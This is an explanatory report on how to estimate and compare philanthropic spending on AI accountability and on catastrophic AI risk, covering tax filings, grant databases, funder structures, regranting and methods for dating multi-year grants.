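# How Much Foundations Spend on AI Accountability and on Catastrophic AI Risk

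## The two groups of funders and why their size is disputed

Two groups of donors fund nonprofit work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The first is mainstream foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur, for which AI is one program among many. Their giving in this area, called AI accountability philanthropy, supports work on AI's effects on rights, fairness, labor, democracy and public oversight. The second group's giving, called catastrophic-risk philanthropy, aims to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as people losing control of AI systems or someone using one to cause mass casualties. The largest funder in this group by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

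Observers disagree about how much each group spends. This is partly because several donors publish little, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

### Mainstream foundations

A foundation is a nonprofit corporation or charitable trust that makes grants, which are gifts of money for a charitable purpose. Candid, the US nonprofit that compiles the largest general database of foundation grants, distinguishes two kinds of grantmaker in *What is a Foundation?*. Private foundations get their money from a family, an individual or a corporation, while grantmaking public charities get it from many sources. Candid gives Ford as an example of a private foundation. Ford's endowment came from a car fortune and MacArthur's from an insurance fortune, and both foundations had funded other causes for decades before they took up AI.

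*Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) described a rough split by source of wealth. Donors who made their money in technology leaned toward projects that promote AI's benefits, while foundations without tech money focused more on its dangers. There were exceptions. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, funds both kinds of work. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an AI enthusiast, was among the donors who gave $26 million between 2017 and 2022 to a program on AI ethics and governance at MIT and Harvard.

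Universities received a significant share of the early accountability money. Other grants went to researchers who had documented harm. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had studied racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and their findings led Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. Gebru's Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on marginalized groups, opened with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and three other funders. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research with advocacy, had received at least $1.9 million by mid-2023 from donors including Ford and MacArthur, and both sums are modest by either foundation's standards.

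In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives the purpose as "making sure people have a stake in the future of artificial intelligence". John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argued there that a handful of companies should not make the decisions alone. The coalition works in five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Each member has to make grants in at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). The members usually support quite different causes, such as the humanities at Mellon and inequality at Ford, so a grant to protect artists' copyright and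 a grant on automated hiring could both count toward the pledge.

### Catastrophic-risk funders

This group grew out of a small intellectual community. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff begin the group's history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. The institute originally aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 it turned to the danger such a system might pose, and a few private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel, kept it funded.

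The field began receiving larger sums in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy began funding the field. Campos and Schiff report that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in AI risk grants and become the field's main grantmaker. Its founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how a given sum can do the most good.

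Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford's center on philanthropy (PACS), Tuna explains that Good Ventures has no staff and that Coefficient Giving does the research and recommends the grants. In 2025, Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI.

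The remaining funders are of several kinds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory that the small grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, profiles thirteen funders in all. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype, was for years the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026 and is giving $29 million of that year's main round, so his fortune now appears under two funders' names. Campos and Schiff regard this reliance on a few rich people as a weakness, citing the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange.

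Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original reasoning was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen add that companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy. They sort their grants into three kinds of work. Visibility means finding out what the most advanced models can do, for instance by testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards include policy proposals and technical research, such as methods for detecting models that misbehave. Capacity means people and institutions, which they support by funding fellowships, courses and career advice. Berger and Oehlsen also write that they often find proposed rules aimed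 at smaller-scale harms too restrictive. Some accountability grantees campaign for rules of roughly that sort, so the two groups' aims can conflict.

### Where the labels fail

Campos and Schiff draw two distinctions that help in sorting grants. The first is between AI as a tool and AI as a domain, meaning a subject of philanthropy in its own right. Grants for using AI as a tool, such as to track wildlife or read medical scans, are called "AI for good". They can be very large. In July 2025 a group of funders including the Gates Foundation and the Ballmer Group promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. That money belongs to neither of the two groups, but a search of grant records for "artificial intelligence" would include it.

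Campos and Schiff's second distinction is between two communities within AI as a domain. The AI ethics community concentrates on bias, transparency, power and inequality. The extreme-risk community concentrates on catastrophes, up to human extinction, and puts more weight on technical research. Campos and Schiff warn that these descriptions "inevitably oversimplify and mischaracterize" many of the people and organizations involved. Members of both communities worry about privacy, manipulation and lost jobs, and want independent audits of AI systems.

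Recent grants confirm the warning. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community projects that shape how AI is governed, build AI on a community's own terms, or challenge AI that does not serve it. This single grant round covers both AI as a tool and AI as a domain. The OpenAI Foundation's program on "AI resilience" covers the safety of AI models, a standard catastrophic-risk topic, and also AI's impact on young people, which an accountability funder might equally support. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits exploring how AI might help their communities, which is mostly AI for good. People also work across the two groups. The co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose organization Project Liberty does not come out of the extreme-risk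 community.

### How the money travels

US private foundations must list every grant they paid during the year on their annual tax return, Form 990-PF, but some philanthropic money is harder to trace.

A philanthropic LLC (limited liability company) is a company that a rich donor uses for giving. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form in 2015. Stanford Social Innovation Review noted that their company could make grants, hold investments and engage in political advocacy without the limits and disclosure requirements that apply to a foundation. The drawback, as Inside Philanthropy's *What is an LLC?* explains, is that donors get a tax deduction only for money the company passes on to charities, not for money they put into it. Some donors use both forms. Omidyar Network invests in businesses through an LLC and makes its grants through a foundation, whose tax returns it publishes.

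A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, known as its sponsor. According to the US Internal Revenue Service, the sponsor has legal control of the money once the donor has paid it in, and the donor may only advise on its use. Tax records therefore show the sponsor as the giver, and the donor's name may appear nowhere.

A regrantor takes money from other funders and makes its own grants with it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Funders Are Handing Off Grant-Making Duties to Intermediaries* reports that the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group, leaves donor-advised funds out of its definition because they generally follow the donor's specific wishes. Both sides of the AI field use regrantors. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for Humanity AI. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organization,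 and by November 2026 BlueDot had given away about $9 million. Adding these two sums may count some dollars twice. 360Giving, which maintains a British standard for publishing grant data, similarly explains that a £1 million grant that a local funder passes on can look like £2 million.

Funding totals depend as much on the stage at which someone counts the money as on its route. A pledge is a public promise to spend a sum over some years, made before the funder has chosen recipients. A commitment is money approved for a named recipient, often payable over several years. A payment is money that reaches a recipient in a given year. Ford Foundation's grant record *General support to strengthen the social sector by advancing knowledge about philanthropy* (2026) shows $600,000 approved for Candid in January 2026, for a grant running to December 2027. The whole $600,000 is a 2026 commitment, though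 some of the payments may fall in 2027.

A large new funder can announce far more than it has paid out. By late September 2026, according to press reporting that Manifund cites, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programs, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. Funders' own wording does little to show which stage a sum has reached, because they use "commit" loosely. For example, Humanity AI "commits" $500 million in its announcement, but that sum is a pledge.

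### What an estimate has to settle

Several camps have a stake in the relative size of the two groups. Campos and Schiff describe resentment between the AI ethics and AI safety communities over public attention and funding. They say some on the ethics side call catastrophic risk a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Smith reports that critics in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated have targeted Coefficient Giving.

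Measuring how much each group gives per year requires specifying which funders and which work to include, and at what stage to count the money. Two figures circulating in 2026 leave part of this unspecified. Humanity AI's figure is $500 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization is on track to commit over $1 billion during the year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

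Coefficient's $1 billion is for grants approved in 2026, while the coalition's $500 million covers five years. The ratio of the totals is two to one, but dividing the $500 million evenly gives $100 million a year and a ratio of ten to one. That may overstate the gap, because Coefficient's total includes grants that recipients will spend over several years. If the average grant ran for two years, for example, the 2026 approvals would supply about $500 million a year and the ratio would be five to one, before adding whatever earlier grants still pay out. Neither figure covers a whole group, since many mainstream foundations are outside Humanity AI and Manifund profiles a dozen catastrophic-risk funders besides Coefficient. The $2 billion that Smith gives for Coefficient's 2026 giving covers every cause it supports, so using it here would produce a misleading ratio of twenty to one.

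A proper estimate requires five steps: recording the grants, classifying them, dating them, adding them up and comparing the totals. One grant can illustrate most of these steps. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Anyone estimating this spending first needs a record of each grant's recipient, amount and date. For the grant to Epoch, that record is a blog post. The same post names three other grants that Manifund could not find in Coefficient's public grants database as of November 1, 2026. One of them, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date.

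Classifying the grant takes judgment because Epoch measures what AI models can do, which fits Coefficient's idea of visibility, but is also adding programs on the economics of AI. A narrow count, which includes only grants that are clearly about catastrophic risk (or, for the other group, clearly about accountability), might leave out some of this money, while a broad count that includes borderline grants would include all of it.

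The estimator must also decide whether to count the full $68 million in 2026 or about $23 million in each of three years. Either choice is defensible if the estimator treats every other grant the same way.

Adding up each group's grants requires checking for money that passed through a regrantor, as with BlueDot, to avoid counting it twice. The two totals can then be compared, but only if they cover the same years, count money at the same stage, and apply the same standard to borderline grants. Humanity AI's $500 million and Coefficient's $1 billion cover different years and count money at different stages.

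## How grants are recorded and dated

In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation gave $800,000 to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. The grant's page on the foundation's website, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, lists the amount, the year and a term of one year and ten months. Tax records and the databases that draw on them take much longer to include such a grant, and they may show a different amount for 2025.

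### The tax return

A private foundation lists its grants in two places on Form 990-PF. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026), line 3a is for all grants the foundation paid during the year, and line 3b is for grants it approved during the year but had not paid by year-end.

If MacArthur paid DAIR half of the $800,000 in 2025 and half in 2026, MacArthur's 2025 return would list $400,000 as paid on line 3a and $400,000 as promised on line 3b. Its 2026 return would list the second $400,000 on line 3a. Adding up line 3a for both years gives the correct $800,000, but including line 3b gives $1.2 million because it counts the second installment twice. The two lines of a single return also don't add up to that year's commitments, since line 3a includes installments on grants from earlier years.

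The foundation must also state each grant's purpose. The IRS does not accept "grant" or "contribution", but it gives "for fellowships" as an acceptable example. A foundation can therefore fill in the column properly without mentioning AI, even if the fellows study only AI.

The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the foundation's tax year ends, and the foundation can get an automatic six-month extension. For a foundation that uses the calendar year, the 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in November with the extension, so a payment from January 2025 might not become public until 22 months later. A foundation whose fiscal year began in July 2025 also files the 2025 form, so its "2025" grants include payments from the first half of 2026.

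A researcher who needs a foundation's return quickly can ask the foundation for a copy. The foundation must send it within 30 days of a written request, unless it has already made the return widely available, for example by posting it online.

### What funders publish themselves

Many funders also list their grants on their own websites, often much sooner and in varying detail. The Gates Foundation's *Partnership on AI* (2026) records a "committed amount" of $114,000 in August 2026 and a duration of six months. The money supports work on an index of how people adopt and use generative AI, but the foundation files the grant under the topic "Data Infrastructure". The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* covers awards since July 2017 and is updated weekly, but it refers readers to the foundation's Form 990-PF for comprehensive details. Lists like these are good evidence of commitments,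 but they seldom give payment dates and so are poor evidence of payments.

Grant databases often describe a grant more fully than a tax return does, though a researcher has to search the right field. In June 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a mainstream foundation, funded work "toward mitigating cybersecurity threats" to US elections. That title does not mention AI, but the longer description in the foundation's *Grants Database* mentions disinformation made with AI and an AI-powered platform that the grant will help build. Other funders write very little. Packard Foundation's *Candid* lists the purpose of the 2026 grant as "for general operating support".

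Coefficient Giving puts basic information about all its grants online by default, but this takes time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, staff usually recommend a grant to another legal entity, which makes its own checks before paying. More than 99% of recommendations have gone through. For a US charity, the checks may involve little more than confirming its tax status, but for a foreign nonprofit they commonly take 45 to 90 days. Coefficient generally confirms that a grant is public only after the payment, which may be why the $160 million grant to Resolution was missing from its public database in early November.

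The resulting entries are fairly informative. In one from before the name change, Open Philanthropy "recommended a grant of $212,510 over two years" for a website on AI risk scenarios. This gives an estimator both the amount committed and the grant's length.

Adding up everything under a funder's AI or technology program without reading the grant descriptions can give misleading totals, because funders reorganize. Ford Foundation set up its current programs in 2018 and applied the label "Other Grantmaking" to older grants that had no direct equivalent in the new structure. Counting by program would therefore miss some earlier grants, and part of any growth after 2018 could be an effect of the relabeling. For recent grants, the same label means that the money came from outside a program's budget. A series that begins in 2018 would have this break in its first year, so an estimator should read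 Ford's 2018 grants one by one or start the Ford series in 2019.

Coefficient Giving changed its name and the labels on its grant programs in November 2025. Until then, one program funded work to build the fields that address catastrophic risks, including AI. Coefficient has since split that program's work between its AI fund and a fund for catastrophic risks in general, although the team and its activities stayed the same. An AI total based on fund names would change at that point even if Coefficient made the same grants.

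### How Candid builds its database

Candid tries to bring all these records together. It processes about three million grants a year, worth more than $180 billion, according to its *Grants data fact sheet*. The data comes from tax agencies, funders, partner organizations, websites and news reports. To load a grant, Candid needs the names of the funder and the recipient, a location, a fiscal year and an amount, but not a description.

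Several sources may describe the same grant, so Candid ranks them under a system it calls "survivorship". Candid replaces a record based on a news item once it has a complete source for that funder's year, such as the funder's tax return (Form 990-PF). A complete list from the funder overrides the tax return. For example, Candid might record the DAIR grant first from a news item, then from MacArthur's tax return, and then from MacArthur's own list if the foundation supplies one.

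This prevents many duplicates, but it can also change what the amounts mean. Most amounts in Candid's database are payments, because they come from tax returns. A funder that sends its own list may instead report authorized amounts, or commitments, which count the full value of each grant in the year it was approved. When a foundation starts sending Candid its own list, its giving could appear to jump that year only because commitments have replaced payments.

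Candid then gives each grant codes for its subject, the people it serves and several other features, unless the funder has supplied the codes. It does this in four ways:

- Software looks for phrases in the description that match a code exactly or very closely.
- A machine learning model, which Candid trained on grants that its staff had coded, reads the title, the description and the program area.
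- Staff review grants of $250,000 or more from 1,000 of the largest US funders, and some others for special projects.
- When the text is too vague for any of this, the grant takes the codes of the organization that received it.

Candid's staff review about 25,000 grants a year, worth $27 billion. These make up less than 1% of the grants but about 15% of the money. The DAIR grant is large enough for staff review, but software would normally code a $100,000 grant. Candid tells its staff not to guess, so they cannot apply a code without some evidence in the text.

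Until November 2024, Candid had no subject code for AI. Griñó (2024), in *Candid updates its taxonomy with community input*, explains that work on AI would previously have come under "Computer science". Candid drew up search terms for its new codes, retrained its model and recoded its existing data, including roughly 30 million grants and other transactions. An AI total for 2018 therefore depends partly on how accurately the retrained model classifies descriptions from 2018. At the time of the change, two of Candid's older products, Foundation Directory and GuideStar, kept the previous codes, so the same search could have produced different totals in different Candid products.

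Tax returns reach Candid six months to two years after foundations file them. Candid considers US data for a given year complete about two years after that year ends, so the 2024 data should be complete around the end of 2026 and the 2025 data around the end of 2027. Anyone now estimating AI grants for 2025 or 2026 has to rely mainly on what funders publish themselves.

For trends over time, Candid recommends the Foundation 1000, a dataset that researchers have to buy. It gets extra checks for completeness and coding, but it covers only grants of $10,000 or more from the 1,000 largest US funders in a given year.

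Candid's finances may affect future data. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As AI Advances, Candid Cuts Staff, Bets Its Future on Data* (2026) reported in February that Candid had laid off 42 people, about a fifth of its staff. Candid projected revenue of $38.5 million for 2025, down from $55 million five years earlier. Its chief executive, Ann Mei Chang, blamed a fall in users and foundations' declining interest in paying for the sector's infrastructure. The Packard Foundation's support for Candid fits this account, falling from $230,000 in 2024 to $180,000 in 2025 and $100,000 in 2026.

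The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reported that some grants had gone missing from IRS tax data over the past several years, for no known reason. Chang and others worried that a short-staffed IRS might not keep releasing data regularly. Candid plans to collect more grant lists directly from foundations, which would help with delays if enough foundations cooperate. But it will have fewer people to do this, and if the cuts affect the staff who code grants by hand, software will do more of the coding.

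### Whose name is on the grant

Tax records show which legal entity paid a grant, which can be quite different from who chose it. Coefficient Giving is a particularly awkward case. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names several kinds of entity that award the grants its staff recommend:

- the Good Ventures Foundation, which is a private foundation
- donor-advised funds
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, which is a public charity
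- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which is a social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity.

Most staff who investigate grants work for an LLC that makes no grants itself. Open Philanthropy had the same basic structure, and its public charity and action fund used its name, so a search covering several years needs both the old and new names.

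Grants from Good Ventures are the easiest to trace, because they appear on a Form 990-PF. Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds are at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, whose returns mix its grants with those of many unrelated donors. Grantees may prefer money from the donor-advised funds because it can help them remain public charities. A US charity can keep that status by showing that enough of its money comes from the public, and Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts toward this test, while money from Good Ventures does not.

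Coefficient also tells grantees that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation "only makes grants in this area at our recommendation". If "this area" includes AI safety, someone estimating spending could reasonably attribute the community foundation's AI safety grants to Coefficient.

The action fund also supports AI safety work, along with many other causes. *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, by Kindora, a company that compiles grant records, lists the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, among the fund's notable grantees.

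Searching Candid for Coefficient Giving as a funder is therefore likely to miss much of its giving, unless Coefficient has sent Candid a full list. But a full list could lead to double counting, because survivorship is a rule for choosing between sources for the same funder. If Coefficient reported a grant under its own name and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's return also listed it, the database might record two grants from two funders.

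Omidyar Network poses a smaller problem. It can support nonprofits through its LLC as well as its foundation, and the LLC's payments do not appear on the foundation's Form 990-PF. Candid would have to learn about them from Omidyar Network itself or from the news. Omidyar Network's *How We Invest* explains that the LLC can fund social welfare organizations, and mentions policy advocacy, ballot initiatives and coalition building as important parts of its work. A count based on tax returns could therefore leave out some of its spending on campaigns for AI regulation, an important part of accountability work. *How We Invest* also gives a total of more than $1.94 billion since the organization began, but $739 million of that went into businesses, so the total does not show how much it has given in grants.

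Donor-advised funds can hide individual donors in the same way. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists grants of $493,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation and $510,000 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA from Founders Pledge, a charity that offers such funds. The amounts match two sums from Jaan Tallinn, the second for a fund that makes grants to reduce AI risk, so the money is probably his. The entries don't mention Tallinn or AI, and they give the purpose of both grants as "fund charitable activities".

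Funders outside the United States are even harder to track. For other countries, Candid relies mainly on what funders report and what its partners contribute, and it says these data cover an unknown portion of grantmaking there. A European foundation that supports digital rights groups may be missing entirely. A rich person who gives directly to a charity may also be missing, because there is no foundation and therefore no grant list.

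These gaps affect both groups of funders, but a search by funder name would probably miss more of the catastrophic-risk money. Ford and MacArthur are private foundations that file a Form 990-PF in their own names, while much catastrophic-risk money passes through donor-advised funds or comes from individuals. Funders' own announcements can supply some of the missing information, which is one reason estimates of catastrophic-risk spending rely on them so heavily.

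### Choosing a year for the money

The estimator has to assign each counted grant to one or more years. This choice can matter a lot, as it does for Coefficient's two large 2026 grants to Resolution and Epoch AI.

Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as a base amount and the other $52 million as dependent on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. The announcement does not state how long the grant lasts. Epoch's $68 million is a three-year renewal, which Coefficient Giving describes as more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years.

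The simplest method is to count a whole grant in the year it is approved. Candid does this with authorized amounts, so a $5 million grant authorized in 2020 and paid over five years appears as $5 million in 2020. This method is the best way to see what a funder is deciding now, but it makes the figures fluctuate. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than the $351 million it committed in all of 2025.

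The last $52 million of the $160 million is conditional, and Resolution may never receive it. Counting the full amount would treat that money as settled, so it seems better to count $108 million and add the rest if the conditions are met, or at least to give both totals.

Another method is to spread each grant evenly over its term, which roughly shows how much work the money supports each year. The result depends on the start date. If Epoch's three-year grant began on October 1, 2026, only about $5.7 million of the first year's $22.7 million would belong to 2026. For Resolution, the estimator also has to guess the term. The full grant would come to $80 million a year over two years, or $40 million a year over four.

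The third method is to count money in the year the recipient gets it. This matches line 3a of the tax return and is the closest of the three to what organizations have in the bank. Neither Coefficient's announcement nor Resolution's includes a payment schedule. Coefficient usually prefers grantees to wait for payment before announcing a grant, so Resolution had probably received some money before its announcement, but how much is unclear. If Good Ventures is the payer and uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 will be due in May 2027, or November with an extension. If a donor-advised fund is the payer, the grant will be on the sponsor's return instead.

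The table shows each method's result for 2026. The even-spreading results are calculated as if both grants cover three full years from January 2026. That is a guess for Resolution and a simplification for Epoch.

| Method | Resolution in 2026 | Epoch AI in 2026 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of approval, full grant | $160 million | $68 million | $228 million |
| Year of approval, without conditional money | $108 million | $68 million | $176 million |
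| Spread over three years, full grant | $53.3 million | $22.7 million | $76 million |
| Spread over three years, without conditional money | $36 million | $22.7 million | $58.7 million |
| As paid | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, although both cover the same grants. Over the full life of the grants, the methods give the same total if conditional money is counted the same way in each. The figures differ most when a funder is growing fast and making long grants, as Coefficient is now.

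Spreading grants over their terms also counts part of earlier grants in the current year. If Coefficient's AI grants all ran for two years, half of the $351 million from 2025 would count toward 2026, along with about $500 million from that year's approvals. The total of about $675 million is a third less than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

Comparing the two groups of funders can mislead when one group's figures are payments and the other's are commitments. Most amounts in Candid's data on mainstream foundations are payments, while Coefficient's own announcements give commitments. Payments tend to lag behind commitments while giving is growing, so comparing these figures would make the foundations look smaller than they are. Coefficient does not publish annual payments for its AI work, so the practical solution is usually to use commitments for both groups, and to spread each grant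 over its term if the question is about annual spending.

A pledge should stay out of all these calculations until the funder names recipients. In May 2026 Humanity AI, the coalition with the five-year pledge, announced "more than $18 million in new grants" (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). Only $8 million of it had recipients. The other $10 million was still a pledge, because it was for an open call that had not yet begun. The same $10 million was in the news again when the call opened in September, so adding the two announcements together would have given $28 million.

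### Counting each dollar once

Regranting can also cause the same money to be counted twice. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) dates one round of grants to May 12. In that round, the Humanity AI coalition's pooled fund awarded $8 million, including $500,000 to DAIR. A record of MacArthur's giving could include its payment into the fund, and a record of the fund's giving could include the grant to DAIR. If the member foundations had paid in exactly $8 million, adding both sets of records would give $16 million.

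MacArthur's $800,000 grant to DAIR went directly to the institute, separately from the pooled fund, so both grants should stay in the count. The count should exclude either the foundations' payments into the fund or the fund's grants.

Counting the payments into the fund shows whose money it is, but those payments may have no specific subject, because the foundations make them before the fund has chosen its grantees. The fund's own grants show what the money is for, but counting them leaves out money the fund has not yet given away or has spent on its own costs. The choice can also change the year in which the money is counted, if a foundation pays in 2025 and the fund makes its grants in 2026. To total AI accountability philanthropy, it is generally better to count the fund's grants, because an estimator can classify each one by subject.

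Candid uses a blunter rule to remove duplicates from its overall totals, excluding every grant to an organization that also appears in the data as a grantmaker. It keeps all the grants when it reports on a single funder. Candid acknowledges that the rule also excludes grants that pay for the recipient's own work.

This could be a serious flaw when counting AI safety grants. The base amount of Resolution's grant includes what Resolution calls "a small regranting budget", for outside alignment research and for shared services that it relies on. If those small grants entered Candid's data, the rule would remove the entire $160 million and leave only the regrants. Similarly, the rule would remove Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, the training organization, and keep the roughly $9 million BlueDot has given away, lowering the total by about $16.6 million.

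A more careful method is to keep the original grant and remove only the regrants it paid for, which requires finding out where the regrantor's money came from. If all of BlueDot's $9 million came from Coefficient's grant, the correct total is $25.6 million. If a third of it came from a donor not otherwise counted, that $3 million is new money and the total is $28.6 million. Regrantors do not always publish their funding sources. When they don't, an estimator can give both totals as a range.

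### Totals that already exist

Neither Candid nor anyone using its data appears to have published a total for grants on AI ethics or governance. The subject code Candid introduced in 2024 makes such a total easier to produce, but a researcher would still have to separate grants for studying or governing AI from grants for using it.

The closest attempt is *AIMS Philanthropy Project* (Herzog, Naik and Khan, 2021), which has a broader scope. It estimated that all philanthropy for AI, machine learning and data science totaled $2.58 billion. The most useful part is the analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants, which found $128 million in the foundation's program on the risks of advanced AI since 2012. The researchers then searched the names and descriptions of the foundation's other grants for relevant terms, looked up some recipients individually, and found another $39 million. Counting by program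 label alone would therefore have missed almost a quarter of the $167 million total, although some of the extra grants were for applying AI.

The overall figure is much less reliable. About $2.2 billion of it comes from articles in The Chronicle of Philanthropy about large gifts, including $300 million from the Knight Foundation for local journalism. Herzog and colleagues also took nonprofits' annual budgets, not grants, from GuideStar (now part of Candid) and added $121 million of these budgets to the total. If a grant elsewhere in the data funded one of these budgets, they counted that money twice.

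Their study also has no separate figure for ethics or governance, and it ends before most of the field's growth. For now, anyone totaling AI accountability philanthropy has to read foundations' grant lists one at a time.

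## Deciding which grants count

Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, as part of an effort to combat bias in AI. The foundation's record of the grant gives a different purpose, "leveraging AI for the benefit of marginalized communities", which sounds like AI for good. An estimator would count the grant as accountability work after reading only the announcement, but might leave it out after reading only the record.

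Reading several sources for every grant takes a long time, so most people who total AI grants instead search for keywords, rely on a database's subject codes, or go by who funded the grant.

### Searching for keywords

A keyword search returns many grants for projects that merely use AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2025 list includes $600,000 for AI fundraising tools for nonprofit newsrooms and $500,000 for the ACLU Foundation, a civil-liberties group, to analyze AI policy and test for online discrimination. Only the ACLU grant is accountability work, but a search for "AI" returns both. Searching for "artificial intelligence" instead would miss them, because both descriptions use the abbreviation.

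Grants that do not mention AI are a bigger problem. Foundations often give general support, which Candid defines as money for an organization's day-to-day costs or for any use it chooses. Suppose a foundation gives a civil-rights group $1 million for general support, and the group spends some of it on a lawsuit over a hiring algorithm. The grant record may contain only the group's name and the words "general support", so adding "algorithm" or "facial recognition" to the search would not find it.

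Looser search terms also bring in many irrelevant results. Herzog and colleagues searched GuideStar's database of nonprofits while compiling their 2021 total of $2.58 billion for AI, machine learning and data science. They found 9,094 organizations that matched both "machine" and "learning", and 272,385 that matched at least one of the two words. After all their searches, they judged only 188 organizations relevant.

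Their project set out to show, on a public website, how much philanthropic money went to these technologies and what it paid for. They drew on five datasets, which measure quite different things:

| Dataset | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants database | $167 million | Grants since 2012 |
| Rockefeller Foundation's grants database | $56 million | Grants since 2014 |
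| The Chronicle of Philanthropy's articles | $2.2 billion | Gifts that the newspaper reported |
| GuideStar | $121 million | Nonprofits' annual budgets |
| Google's AI for Social Good program | $25 million | Awards to 20 competition winners |

The sum therefore combines one year of budgets with several years of grants. The budget total is incomplete because many of the 188 organizations had not reported a budget. A few very large gifts dominate the newspaper figure. They include $355 million from the investor Stephen Schwarzman, which is more than twice the total for Open Philanthropy.

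Some of the Rockefeller figures conflict. Herzog and colleagues found $36.5 million in relevant grants outside the foundation's data and technology program. But their breakdown of that money by program lists $69 million for food alone, and its ten largest entries add up to about $398 million. The larger figures probably cover all of Rockefeller's grants in those areas.

The study's categories are a more serious limitation for measuring accountability spending. Herzog and colleagues divided the money mainly by technology, with $945 million for AI, $326 million for machine learning, $408 million for data science and $831 million for combinations of them. Only the remaining $69 million is categorized by use, for applying the technology to social problems. A grant to study bias in a machine learning system and a grant to build one could both come under machine learning, so readers can't calculate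 an accountability total from the published categories.

### Relying on subject codes

Candid introduced its general code for AI in November 2024. It does not appear to have a code for AI ethics, governance or safety, since Griñó mentions none when announcing the changes. Candid makes its full list of codes available, and researchers should check the current version before buying data.

Candid could add narrower codes. The same update divided climate change into mitigation and adaptation, for example. *Open for comment* (Griñó, 2023) listed the tests that Candid applied to proposed codes. A term had to be widely used and fit enough grants to be worth searching for, and an existing code could not already cover it. Only 19 of the 205 changes Candid proposed at that stage were new subjects. Candid expects its next update three to four years after the last one, so it may not add a code for AI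 safety or AI ethics before 2027 or 2028.

For now, the AI code covers both AI for good and work on AI's dangers. A researcher could try to isolate accountability grants by requiring a second code, such as one for civil rights, but this works only if whoever coded the grants applied both codes consistently.

Selecting grants by a funder's topic labels can miss relevant ones. The Ford Foundation approved $1 million in core support for DAIR in October 2021 under the topic "Technology". In August 2023 it approved another $1.1 million, described in the same words, under both "Technology" and "Civil and Human Rights". A search that required both topics would find only the 2023 grant, so Ford would seem to have started funding DAIR nearly two years later than it did.

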